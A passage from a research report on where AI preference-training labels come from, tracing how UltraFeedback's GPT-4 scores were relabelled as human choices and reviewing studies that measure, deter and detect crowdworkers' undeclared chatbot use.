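| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | ChatGPT users; 17 models | Three to five people per pair | Unaided, as recorded |
| ActiveUltraFeedback (2026) | Existing datasets; 30 models | A judge model | Unchecked |
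| Large-versus-small pairs (2025) | Existing prompts; two models | Nobody, since a rule favors the larger model | Unchecked |

### How GPT-4's scores became what "the user chose"

UltraFeedback shows how a clear record can fade. Its original form contains scores, not choices, and later users had to turn the scores into preferences. Suppose GPT-4 gave these scores to the four responses to one prompt:

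| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

At this stage, a reader can easily find out that no person made the choices. The paper's title includes the words "AI Feedback", its comparison of datasets lists the annotator as "AI", and GPT-4's written reasons accompany the scores.

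Cui and colleagues then averaged the four scores to train one of their reward models, and the software company Argilla did the same for a version that others could download. Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO*, a page that collects Argilla's versions, includes a note that this one uses "the average of the preference ratings" for the four qualities. (DPO is a method that trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs.) The note is accurate but omits that GPT-4 gave the ratings, so readers have to follow the reference to the original dataset to learn that.

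The winner also depends on how the four scores are weighted. Response B scores higher than A on truthfulness and honesty, while A scores higher on instruction following and helpfulness. A wins only because the average weights all four equally. If truthfulness and honesty counted double, B would win by 4.50 to 4.33. GPT-4 also gave each response one overall score in a separate step, and ranking by that score could produce a different winner.

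The top response then becomes "chosen", and a random one of the other three becomes "rejected". Melikidze and colleagues attribute this rule to Cui and colleagues, although the main text of the UltraFeedback paper describes only the scoring and averaging. In the example, the final row has a one in three chance of listing A as chosen and B as rejected. GPT-4 scored both responses, but neither GPT-4 nor a person chose between them.

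Four responses can form six pairs, and this rule keeps one. A copy of the binarized data, which pairs one chosen response with one rejected response, has 61,966 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, compared with 340,025 pairs in the original count. Each row in this copy gives a single score for each response, so users can see how close the two were. It omits the four separate scores, so users can't see why one response was chosen over the other. The column descriptions don't explain where the single score came from.

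*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, tested what the binarized labels favor by rescoring 500 random pairs with other reward models. A general-purpose Skywork model that hadn't been trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the chosen-or-rejected order on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM's general score agreed on 74.6%. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%. The abstract interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. But 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the labels may instead have little to do with safety in either direction. All the scorers were models, so the test can't show which order people would have preferred.

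The data site Baselight also has a copy of the binarized data, taken from a listing on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Baselight's *Ultrafeedback Binarized* describes the two main columns as the message "that the user chose" and the message "that the user rejected". It recommends the data for studying "how people think" and doesn't mention GPT-4. It lists Hugging Face's hub, not Cui and colleagues, as the source to credit, and gives the license as CC0, which waives all rights. Anyone who started from this page would be wrong about the annotator and would find no hint that OpenAI's terms might matter.

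### Papers and catalogs that treat the labels as human

Research papers can create the same impression without stating anything false. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write that human preference data typically consists of pairs for which "one or more human raters" mark the better response. They then test chatbots on UltraFeedback alongside HH-RLHF and other datasets, which they describe in an appendix.

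The paper's main argument concerns the mathematics of training and probably doesn't depend on who made the labels. But the low score on UltraFeedback means the chatbots' rankings failed to match GPT-4's. A reader who applied the paper's definition to every dataset would think the chatbots' rankings had failed to match people's.

The source of the labels matters more in the study by Liu and colleagues, because they assume that each label comes from a human annotator. They estimate that an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish a careful annotator from a careless one in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The number depends on how often the two responses are nearly equal, because a careful person's choices on such pairs look much like random ones.

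For UltraFeedback, the closeness of responses was measured with GPT-4's scores, as described in an appendix. The estimate therefore reflects how clearly GPT-4 distinguishes the responses. People might find the same pairs easier or harder to separate, so a company that hires human annotators should test the figure before relying on it.

Some records correct or clarify where the labels came from. Liu and colleagues cite the UltraFeedback paper by its earlier title, which included the phrase "high-quality feedback". The 2024 version has "Scaled AI Feedback" instead, so the title alone now shows that the annotator was a model. Stanford's AIMS Lab catalogs the dataset under "Human Preference & Alignment" but describes the scale as a "GPT-4 preference rating".

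Another copy on Baselight is listed under a name that includes "human preference data". A Kaggle user had reformatted the data as extra training material for a competition on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. According to the description, GPT-4 served as judge, "as a proxy for human preference rating". This is clear on the page, but the rows that a competitor would load don't include it.

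Argilla also removed prompts that came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because training on them would expose models to the test questions. It made another version that keeps every rejected response instead of one chosen at random. Neither change affects what a user learns about the annotator.

Catalogs can also misattribute a dataset. A library record, *Ultrafeedback* (2024), gives the data a permanent identifier for citations but credits it to Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, who did not make it. Its homepage link leads to the binarized copy. A researcher who cited this record would send readers to the wrong team, and they would need an extra step to reach the paper that names GPT-4.

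### Checks behind the word "human"

Human labels can also change meaning during conversion. HelpSteer's contractors scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Liu and colleagues converted these human scores into preferences with a formula that averaged all five. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 1 for complexity and verbosity, for an average of 2.2. A second scores 2 for helpfulness and correctness and 3 for everything else, for an average of 2.6. The second becomes the preferred response because it is longer and more complex, even though the contractors rated the first as more helpful and more correct.

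The quality controls on human datasets mostly test whether labels are good, not whether a person made them unaided. HelpSteer used reviewers and automated checks to catch poor annotations. If a contractor had copied a sensible score from a chatbot, it could have passed every check.

HelpSteer3's controls could even favor labels that annotators got from a chatbot against the rules. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement among annotators to strict recruitment, the removal of people who performed poorly and a filter that keeps the three scores that agree best. Suppose five people judge a pair of responses. Three work unaided and give −2, −1 and 2, while two ask the same chatbot and both give 2. The filter keeps the three scores of 2, so the second response wins clearly, even though the unaided scores average −0.33, slightly in favor of the first. The remaining scores agree perfectly,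 so the rule-breaking would raise agreement, the usual measure of quality.

In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI tended to give strong preferences, with scores clustering around −2 and 2, while those from the vendor Translated more often gave scores near the middle. This difference doesn't show that any annotator used a chatbot. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that Translated's items were easier and the responses therefore closer in quality. They can't separate the two explanations because the vendors worked on different items. Giving both vendors some of the same items would have helped, and mixing in items that the researchers had watched people label unaided would have provided a standard for comparison.

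## Estimates of undeclared model use by paid annotators

Estimates of undeclared model use by paid annotators vary from 1% to more than 80%, largely because they count different things in different places. Some researchers have measured it from workers' text, keystrokes or chat histories, and others have asked workers and researchers about it. Journalists have obtained documents and accounts from inside annotation companies.

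Almost all the measurements come from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two crowdwork platforms where people do small paid tasks online. Prolific specializes in research studies. Most of the measurements count any use of a model, whether or not the instructions allowed it.

### Writing tasks in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) produced an early, often-cited estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They repeated a 2019 task in which Mechanical Turk workers summarized the abstracts of medical papers. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 46 summaries of about 100 words each, at $1 per summary.

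General detectors of AI text did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, flagged only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained a classifier for this task. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries written before ChatGPT existed. For model-written examples, the team gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of the summaries held back from training.

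The classifier estimates the probability that a model wrote each summary. Counting every summary above 50% as model-written gave 21 of 46, or 46%. A stricter cutoff of 98% gave 15, or 33%. The published range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the two cutoffs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with 95% confidence intervals that together run from 20% to 61%.

The task page also logged keystrokes, including copying and pasting. The classifier did not use these logs, so the team could treat them as a separate check. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They had pasted something into the other 41, but often only phrases from the abstract. The team therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each of these summaries shared with its abstract. In 13 cases the overlap was under 10%, and the classifier attributed ten of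 those to a model, as one would expect if the workers had pasted in ChatGPT's answer.

Five correct verdicts are weak evidence, however, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about 5% of the time. The task also favored model use, because summarizing a medical abstract is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot. Choosing the better of two short answers takes less effort, so workers may have less reason to use a model.

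### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Any detector misses some model-written text and flags some human text, so the share it flags differs from the true share:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The detection rate is the proportion of model-assisted items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of unaided items that it flags. Rearranging gives the correction:

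true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 27.5% of responses, catches 80% of model-assisted ones and wrongly flags 5% of unaided ones. The true share of assisted responses is then (27.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 30%. In a batch of 1,000, the detector would miss 60 assisted responses and wrongly flag 35 unaided ones, so the raw figure is 2.5 percentage points too low.

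The estimate depends heavily on the detector's two error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of unaided responses, the same 27.5% would imply a true share of only 12.5%. Low rates of assistance are especially hard to measure. If 1% of responses were assisted, a detector with the original error rates would flag 5.75% of all responses, and about six in seven of the flagged responses would be unaided.

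Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied an equivalent correction in a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). In July 2023 they gave the summarizing task to 161 Prolific workers, without instructions about AI. The classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries, and the correction raised this to 35.4%. The error rates used in the correction may be too low, because they came from the classifier's training data and classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on text they have already seen.

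A second experiment that month, with 720 workers, compared detection with confession. Some of the workers again faced no restrictions. For them, the study's 2023 preprint, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, gives three measures of model use:

| Measure | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 27.6% |
| Workers' own answers afterwards | 15.8% |
| Strong traces in the log | 10.9% |

The strong traces of model use were finishing faster than anyone could read and type, or pasting text with line breaks typical of ChatGPT's website. The team treated the number of workers who left them as a lower bound on model use. Across the experiment, 31 workers left such traces, but only 11 of them admitted using a model, even though the researchers had promised to pay them regardless. Together, the two experiments support an estimate that about 30% of uninstructed workers used a model on this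 task in 2023.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of Prolific have produced lower figures. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies from May to July 2025. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The team then checked the keystrokes for each flagged answer to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted text that apparently came from elsewhere, despite measures to deter them. Keystrokes can't show whether the source was a chatbot or another person.

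Model use can depend more on the platform than on the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from outside, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using a model. One participant pasted in "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and deleted it before submitting. The checks flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

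Both groups lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%, so those usual screening rules didn't protect the Mechanical Turk sample. But the 83.7% may not represent 41 independent people, because about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The platform's data quality problems also began long before chatbots.

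Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of completed tasks. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated both sets of data. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of them, the worker had messaged ChatGPT while the task was open. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer in those exchanges. It found such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, with no detectable increase over the three years.

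One of the researchers coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the labeling model on 88. Even if every overlapping submission had been assisted, the share would have been only 1.8%. The larger uncertainty comes from chats missing from the histories. About three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots more than once a month, and the team didn't collect those chats. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably ask for help more often than other workers do. Sehgal and colleagues couldn't tell which bias was larger.

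Of the same 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. This fits with the 1% figure because each worker had made about 1,750 submissions on average. A worker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it on each task would have a better than 80% chance of using it at least once over that many tasks. The share of workers who have ever used a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many labels it affected.

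Assistance was also very uneven, with 21 workers, about 5% of the group, accounting for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% average is a poor guide for a dataset labeled by a few dozen people, since most such datasets would contain very little assistance and one with a heavy user could contain a lot.

Here are the main measurements together:

| Study | Platform and period | What it counted | Estimate |
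|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries that a classifier attributed to a model | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention* | Prolific, July 2023 | The same, corrected for errors | 35.4% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Participants who couldn't have typed their answers | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Participants with suspicious pasting or an admission | 8% |
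| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | The same | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions with visible ChatGPT help | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Workers who ever had such help | 68.4% |

These studies concern people who get help from a model. Software that completes a whole survey without a person is a separate and, so far, apparently smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool.

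Commercial interests are also present in the debate over how serious the problem is. In *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that *PNAS* rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) question the evidence that AI contamination of surveys is substantial. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues, who declared no competing interests, also concluded that AI assistance doesn't currently threaten the existence of online research. Another measurement is due from Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), whose registered experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, runs until the end of December 2026 with about 3,000 Prolific participants and comparison groups from other platforms.

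### Choosing and rating

Most of these methods don't work on preference labels, which are choices or ratings. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors rely on features of written text that a multiple-choice answer doesn't have. Paste logs fail too, because a worker can show a question to a chatbot and click its answer without pasting anything into the form.

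Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether the people they flagged had also used a model for the multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of that group answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Some of the flagged participants may have pasted in model-written paragraphs and then answered the remaining questions carelessly themselves.

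The study by Sehgal and colleagues offers the most relevant figure because chat histories can reveal help with choosing an answer as easily as help with writing one. Among assisted submissions, 52.6% included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer such as a number. These made up about 0.5% of all submissions. The team didn't count how many submissions asked for ratings, so this figure isn't the rate of assistance in rating tasks. The category also includes calculations and factual questions, which have little in common with judging which of two responses is better.

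The rate could well be higher in commercial annotation. Assistance was more likely on longer and better-paid submissions, and the team excluded tasks longer than two hours, while professional annotators may compare chatbot answers all day.

Buyers can't learn much about model use from which submissions they approve, either. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same as for unassisted ones. They also approved all 60 submissions in which the chat showed that the instructions had banned AI.

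### What workers and researchers report

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific participants and promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their chances of taking part in future studies. Of these participants, 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter used one sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better may have no opinion of their own, unlike someone who asks it to polish an opinion they already hold.

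Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 and got a much lower figure. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing which statements are true of them. One group reported how many of three harmless statements were true, and another group did the same with the AI statement added. The difference between the groups' averages gives an estimate of the share of people who had used AI. This estimate was 14.2%, close enough to the direct answers that the gap could be chance.

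A rough calculation suggests that both figures are still too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Among the weekly users who donated their histories, 68.4% had used it on a study at some point. If the same were true of the surveyed weekly users, the share among all surveyed workers would be at least 43%. The two groups may differ, since the donors had volunteered for two studies and more of them were American. People may also forget a single question they asked two years ago, or not think of it as AI help.

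Self-reports are most useful as a rough minimum estimate of model use. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the Prolific participants admitted using a model, including the four whose paste logs had been flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% admitted it, but the researchers suspect that some of them ticked boxes at random.

Researchers' impressions are less direct evidence of what workers do. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses through crowdwork, 44 had noticed workers using models. This is a share of researchers, so the share of responses affected could be very small. The survey also probably attracted people who were already worried about the problem. But some of the other 56 may have received model-written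 text without noticing it.

Their evidence was mostly circumstantial. Of the 44, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and the same number had noticed unusually fast work, while only nine mentioned workers who had told them. (Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, too.)

What the 44 did with the suspect data bears directly on label provenance. They could give more than one answer:

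| Action | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded the responses | 25 (56.8%) |
| Kept them with a flag | 12 (27.3%) |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 (25.0%) |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 (13.6%) |

A flag lets later users of the data see that the researcher suspected a response was model-written, as long as the flag survives copying and conversion. The six who kept suspected responses untreated passed on text that later users would take for human. Six is a small number, but responses that nobody suspects also enter datasets without a flag.

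### Reports from commercial annotation

No one has published a measurement of model use among contractors who work for annotation vendors, and what is known comes mainly from the press. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, describes the work of hundreds of contractors for OpenAI. They read a real user's ChatGPT conversation, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible responses.

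Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom said that people had been dismissed for it. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

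One of the documents contains instructions for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. It bans GPTZero and all other detection tools because they "are not reliable." Reviewers may not use AI themselves, not even Grammarly or AI translation. They should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue," and the signs they look for include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

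Most of those signs appear in written critiques. A contractor who copied a chatbot's rating but wrote the critique personally, without rushing, would show none of them. The dismissals probably overrepresent people who had a model write their critiques, since a copied rating would be much harder for a reviewer to spot.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Its statement doesn't cover the labels that person had already delivered, so a buyer would need to know whether Mercor withdrew them, had someone else redo them or left them in place.

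Futurism had earlier reported on a program run by another vendor, Scale AI, to train Google's AI systems, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* The program was supposed to employ experts, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "GPT-generated thought processes", and in many cases still got paid. The documents show undeclared model use in one Scale AI program, but they don't concern NVIDIA's HelpSteer, which Scale AI also worked on.

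Case reports like these show that undeclared use happens in commercial annotation and that some companies look for it, but they can't provide a rate. "Tons" of people in a workforce of more than ten thousand could be 1% or 20%, and the number caught depends on how hard the reviewers look. Contractors who talk to journalists are also unlikely to be typical.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox of sometimes choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. If no model was involved, those labels would count as unaided on the seven-grade scale.

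## Tests of ways to deter and detect undeclared model use

A buyer of labels can try to stop annotators from using models or to identify those who do. Trials show that requests and technical obstacles can reduce model use but don't end it. Most detection methods rely on written text, which a preference label doesn't contain. One statistical method works on choices alone, but its developers have tested it only against simulated cheaters.

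### Requests and obstacles

The main evidence on deterrence comes from the second summarizing experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, which randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. The versions combined three request conditions with three obstacle conditions. Workers received no request about AI, an indirect request to summarize the abstract "in your own words", or a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The task either had no obstacle, showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, or disabled copying and pasting.

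The team's classifier gave these estimates of the share of summaries written by a model:

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated model use from 27.6% to about 16%, a drop of 42% that the paper describes as nearly half. Averaged over the other conditions, the image lowered model use by 7.6 percentage points, the block on copying and pasting by 7.0 and the direct request by 5.8. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could be chance.

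The obstacles probably worked by making chatbots less convenient to use. Workers who admitted using a model finished the task in 21.9% less time overall, but the team found no statistically significant time saving among workers who faced an obstacle.

The direct request seems to have reduced workers' admissions of model use more than their actual use. In Veselovsky and colleagues' preprint, the request without any obstacle lowered the classifier's estimate of model use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, while the share of workers who admitted using a model fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Each group had only about 80 workers, so these figures are rough, but they fit the team's warning that strict rules can make workers more reluctant to confess. Blocking copy and paste also makes model use harder to detect, because it removes one of the best clues.

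The trial also measured quality, using the share of the abstract's essential keywords that each summary kept as a proxy. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of them, compared with 31.2% for the others. Model-written summaries of the same abstract also shared more wording with each other, scoring 45.6% on a measure of overlap, compared with 27.1% for human-written ones. A buyer who only wants good summaries might therefore prefer the model's, but using them would lose much of the information about how people differ.

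Deterrence had no measurable effect on variety. Even the strictest versions changed the origin of only about 12 summaries in 100, which may be too few to move the average much. Directly asking workers not to use AI lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. The team suggests that these workers may have avoided reusing the abstract's phrases, so the request may have made some unaided summaries worse.

Xu and Malkin tested similar measures in their 2025 survey about drones. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree to complete the survey without AI. None showed signs of model use, compared with four of another 50 who were not asked. This difference is too small to show that the request worked, because all four would have fallen into the same group about 12% of the time if it had no effect.

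On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% may have used a model. The estimate was 83.7% with pasting enabled, but it used different criteria because paste logs were available. Answers were also worse with pasting disabled. About 29% of participants replied "yes" or "no" to open questions or wrote something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use.

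A written request may work better on software that fills in surveys by itself. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents, which are programs that operate websites for a user, on a survey with and without a request not to use AI. Gemini's agent never completed either version. Claude's completed the survey in 17 of 30 attempts without the request and in none with it. Perplexity's dropped from 21 of 30 to 7. When Claude's and Perplexity's agents finished a survey, they nearly always answered "yes" to the question about AI use. These companies may have changed their agents since, but a request and a question take almost no effort to add.

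These trials all measured written answers. Blocking copy and paste would probably do less to protect preference labels, which take only a click.

### Signs in the text and in how people work

The text classifier in the summarizing trial caught more than 96% of the model-written summaries held back from its training, and at least 99% of the summaries it flagged came from a model. But the test summaries covered the same 16 abstracts as the training examples, and the same two OpenAI models had written the artificial ones. The test therefore didn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar text, which is harder to classify.

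Veselovsky and colleagues also compared their classifier with GPTZero. In their first experiment the two tools gave fairly similar totals, 33.3% and 28.5%, but in the second they disagreed on about one summary in seven. A classifier can therefore give a reasonable estimate for a whole batch and still be poor grounds for accusing a particular worker. Human readers also make mistakes. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, they identified the source of a text correctly 76% of the time.

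Researchers can check keystroke records for evidence of undeclared model use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that participants whose keystrokes didn't match their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Ordinary quality checks could therefore favor people who got outside help. The participants with mismatched keystrokes were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their answers to related questions were less consistent.

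Timing is less reliable. The summarizing trial set upper limits of 400 words a minute for reading and 80 for typing. Under those limits, reading a 400-word abstract and typing a 100-word summary takes at least two and a quarter minutes, so anyone who finished sooner must have had help. Few honest workers would fail this test, but it misses model users who take longer. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected model users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else.

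Researchers can also record how often a participant leaves the survey window. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends this for detecting people who use a model for only part of a task. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching identified suspected model users with 79.9% accuracy, but only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been 77% accurate.

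When an annotator clicks a preference label, window switching may be the only one of these signs to appear, and it is especially ambiguous for this task. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 encouraged annotators to check facts online, so a conscientious annotator would often have left the window.

### Attention checks and platform checks

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose "disagree". It was designed to catch people who aren't reading, not chatbots. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that takes surveys by itself, and its answers passed standard quality checks. In the abstract of a 2025 paper, Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a person (the abstract appears in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

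Open-ended questions may be more revealing. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected model users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so some of the difference may be due to the platform's workers rather than chatbots. Newer models may also answer differently.

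Prolific runs its own "authenticity checks", which researchers can add to a study. The first, introduced in May 2025, examines more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and switching tabs, while someone answers a question. The second, from February 2026, looks for automated software. According to Prolific's guide for researchers, the first check works only on free-text questions, while the second works on every type. Neither is designed to detect a person who reads a chatbot's opinion and then clicks a rating.

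Prolific reports that 98.7% of the first check's flags are correct and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. In a separate test that Retraction Watch describes, the company's checker correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given external researchers access to the tool. The sample is also so small that a checker that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the 124 people.

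### Scoring annotators by their choices

Zhang and colleagues developed a method that needs no text or behavioral records. It builds on peer prediction, which scores people's answers by comparing them with other people's rather than with known correct answers. Careful annotators should agree more often than chance, but annotators who copy the same chatbot also do.

The method therefore gives credit only for agreement that a model can't explain. The buyer first has a model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within each group, the score for an annotator is:

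score = agreement with a peer on the same item − agreement with a peer on different items

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge 100 items on which a model preferred response A. Both choose A on 70 items and B on 20. They differ on the other 10, and each chooses A 75 times in total. They agree on 90% of the items. Ana's choice on one item matches Ben's choice on a different item about 62.5% of the time, because both often choose A. Ana's score is the difference, 0.275.

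Now suppose Ana copies the model and chooses A every time. Her answers match Ben's 75% of the time on both the same items and different items, so her score is zero. If she picks at random, both rates are 50% and her score is again zero. The buyer repeats the calculation for items where the model preferred B and takes a weighted average. For labels on a longer scale, the method uses the data to determine which answers count as agreeing, so a 3 and a 4 might match.

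This method suits preference labels because it needs only the choices themselves. But it requires at least two annotators for each item, so it doesn't work on datasets with one label per pair.

The method assumes that, after accounting for the buyer's model labels, two careful people agree with each other more than two chatbot users do, and more than a chatbot user does with a careful person. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, careful work earns a higher expected score than copying a model or guessing on some or all of the items. The proof doesn't cover an annotator who weighs a chatbot's opinion against their own. The method can therefore identify labels that a model effectively made, but may miss consulted labels on the seven-grade scale.

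The team checked the assumption using judgments of social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled by several people. Five models labeled the same items three times. The assumption generally held when the buyer and the cheaters used the same model, but often failed when they used different ones. The team suggests that a buyer who doesn't know which model annotators might be using calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest result.

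To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters who copied a model, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by the chance that a genuine annotator scores higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the chatbot comparisons, with cheaters copying GPT-4, the method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. On the social media labels, it scored 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 to 0.02 above the best alternative.

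Those results support the method for preference labels, with some reservations. The simulation treated all the original annotators as honest, although some may have used chatbots. Some of these annotators scored below the average cheater. Simpler methods can work better when there are few chatbot users or when they all use different models, because the chatbot users' answers then stand out. The tests used older models, and current ones may agree with people more closely. Zhang and colleagues warn that where models judge much better than people, the score could reward the wrong answers.

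### How often a flag is wrong

A detector's error rates don't directly give the chance that a flagged worker used a model. That chance also depends on how common model use is:

share of flagged workers who used a model = (share using × detection rate) / (share using × detection rate + share not using × false-positive rate)

If 30% of a group of 1,000 workers use a model, the same detector, with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, flags 240 users and 35 innocent workers, so 87% of the flagged workers had used a model. If only 5% use one, it flags 40 users and about 48 innocent workers, so only 46% of the flagged workers had used a model and most of the accusations would be false.

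The next table gives the share of flagged workers who used a model, with the detection rate still at 80%. The last column uses the false-positive rate that Prolific reports.

| Workers using a model | 5% false positives | 0.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 64% | 94% |
| 5% | 46% | 88% |
| 1% | 14% | 57% |

Prolific's 98.7% figure therefore can't apply to every study. If the company measured both of its published rates on the same test, the formula implies that about 30% or more of the test answers came from a model. In a study where few participants use a model, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

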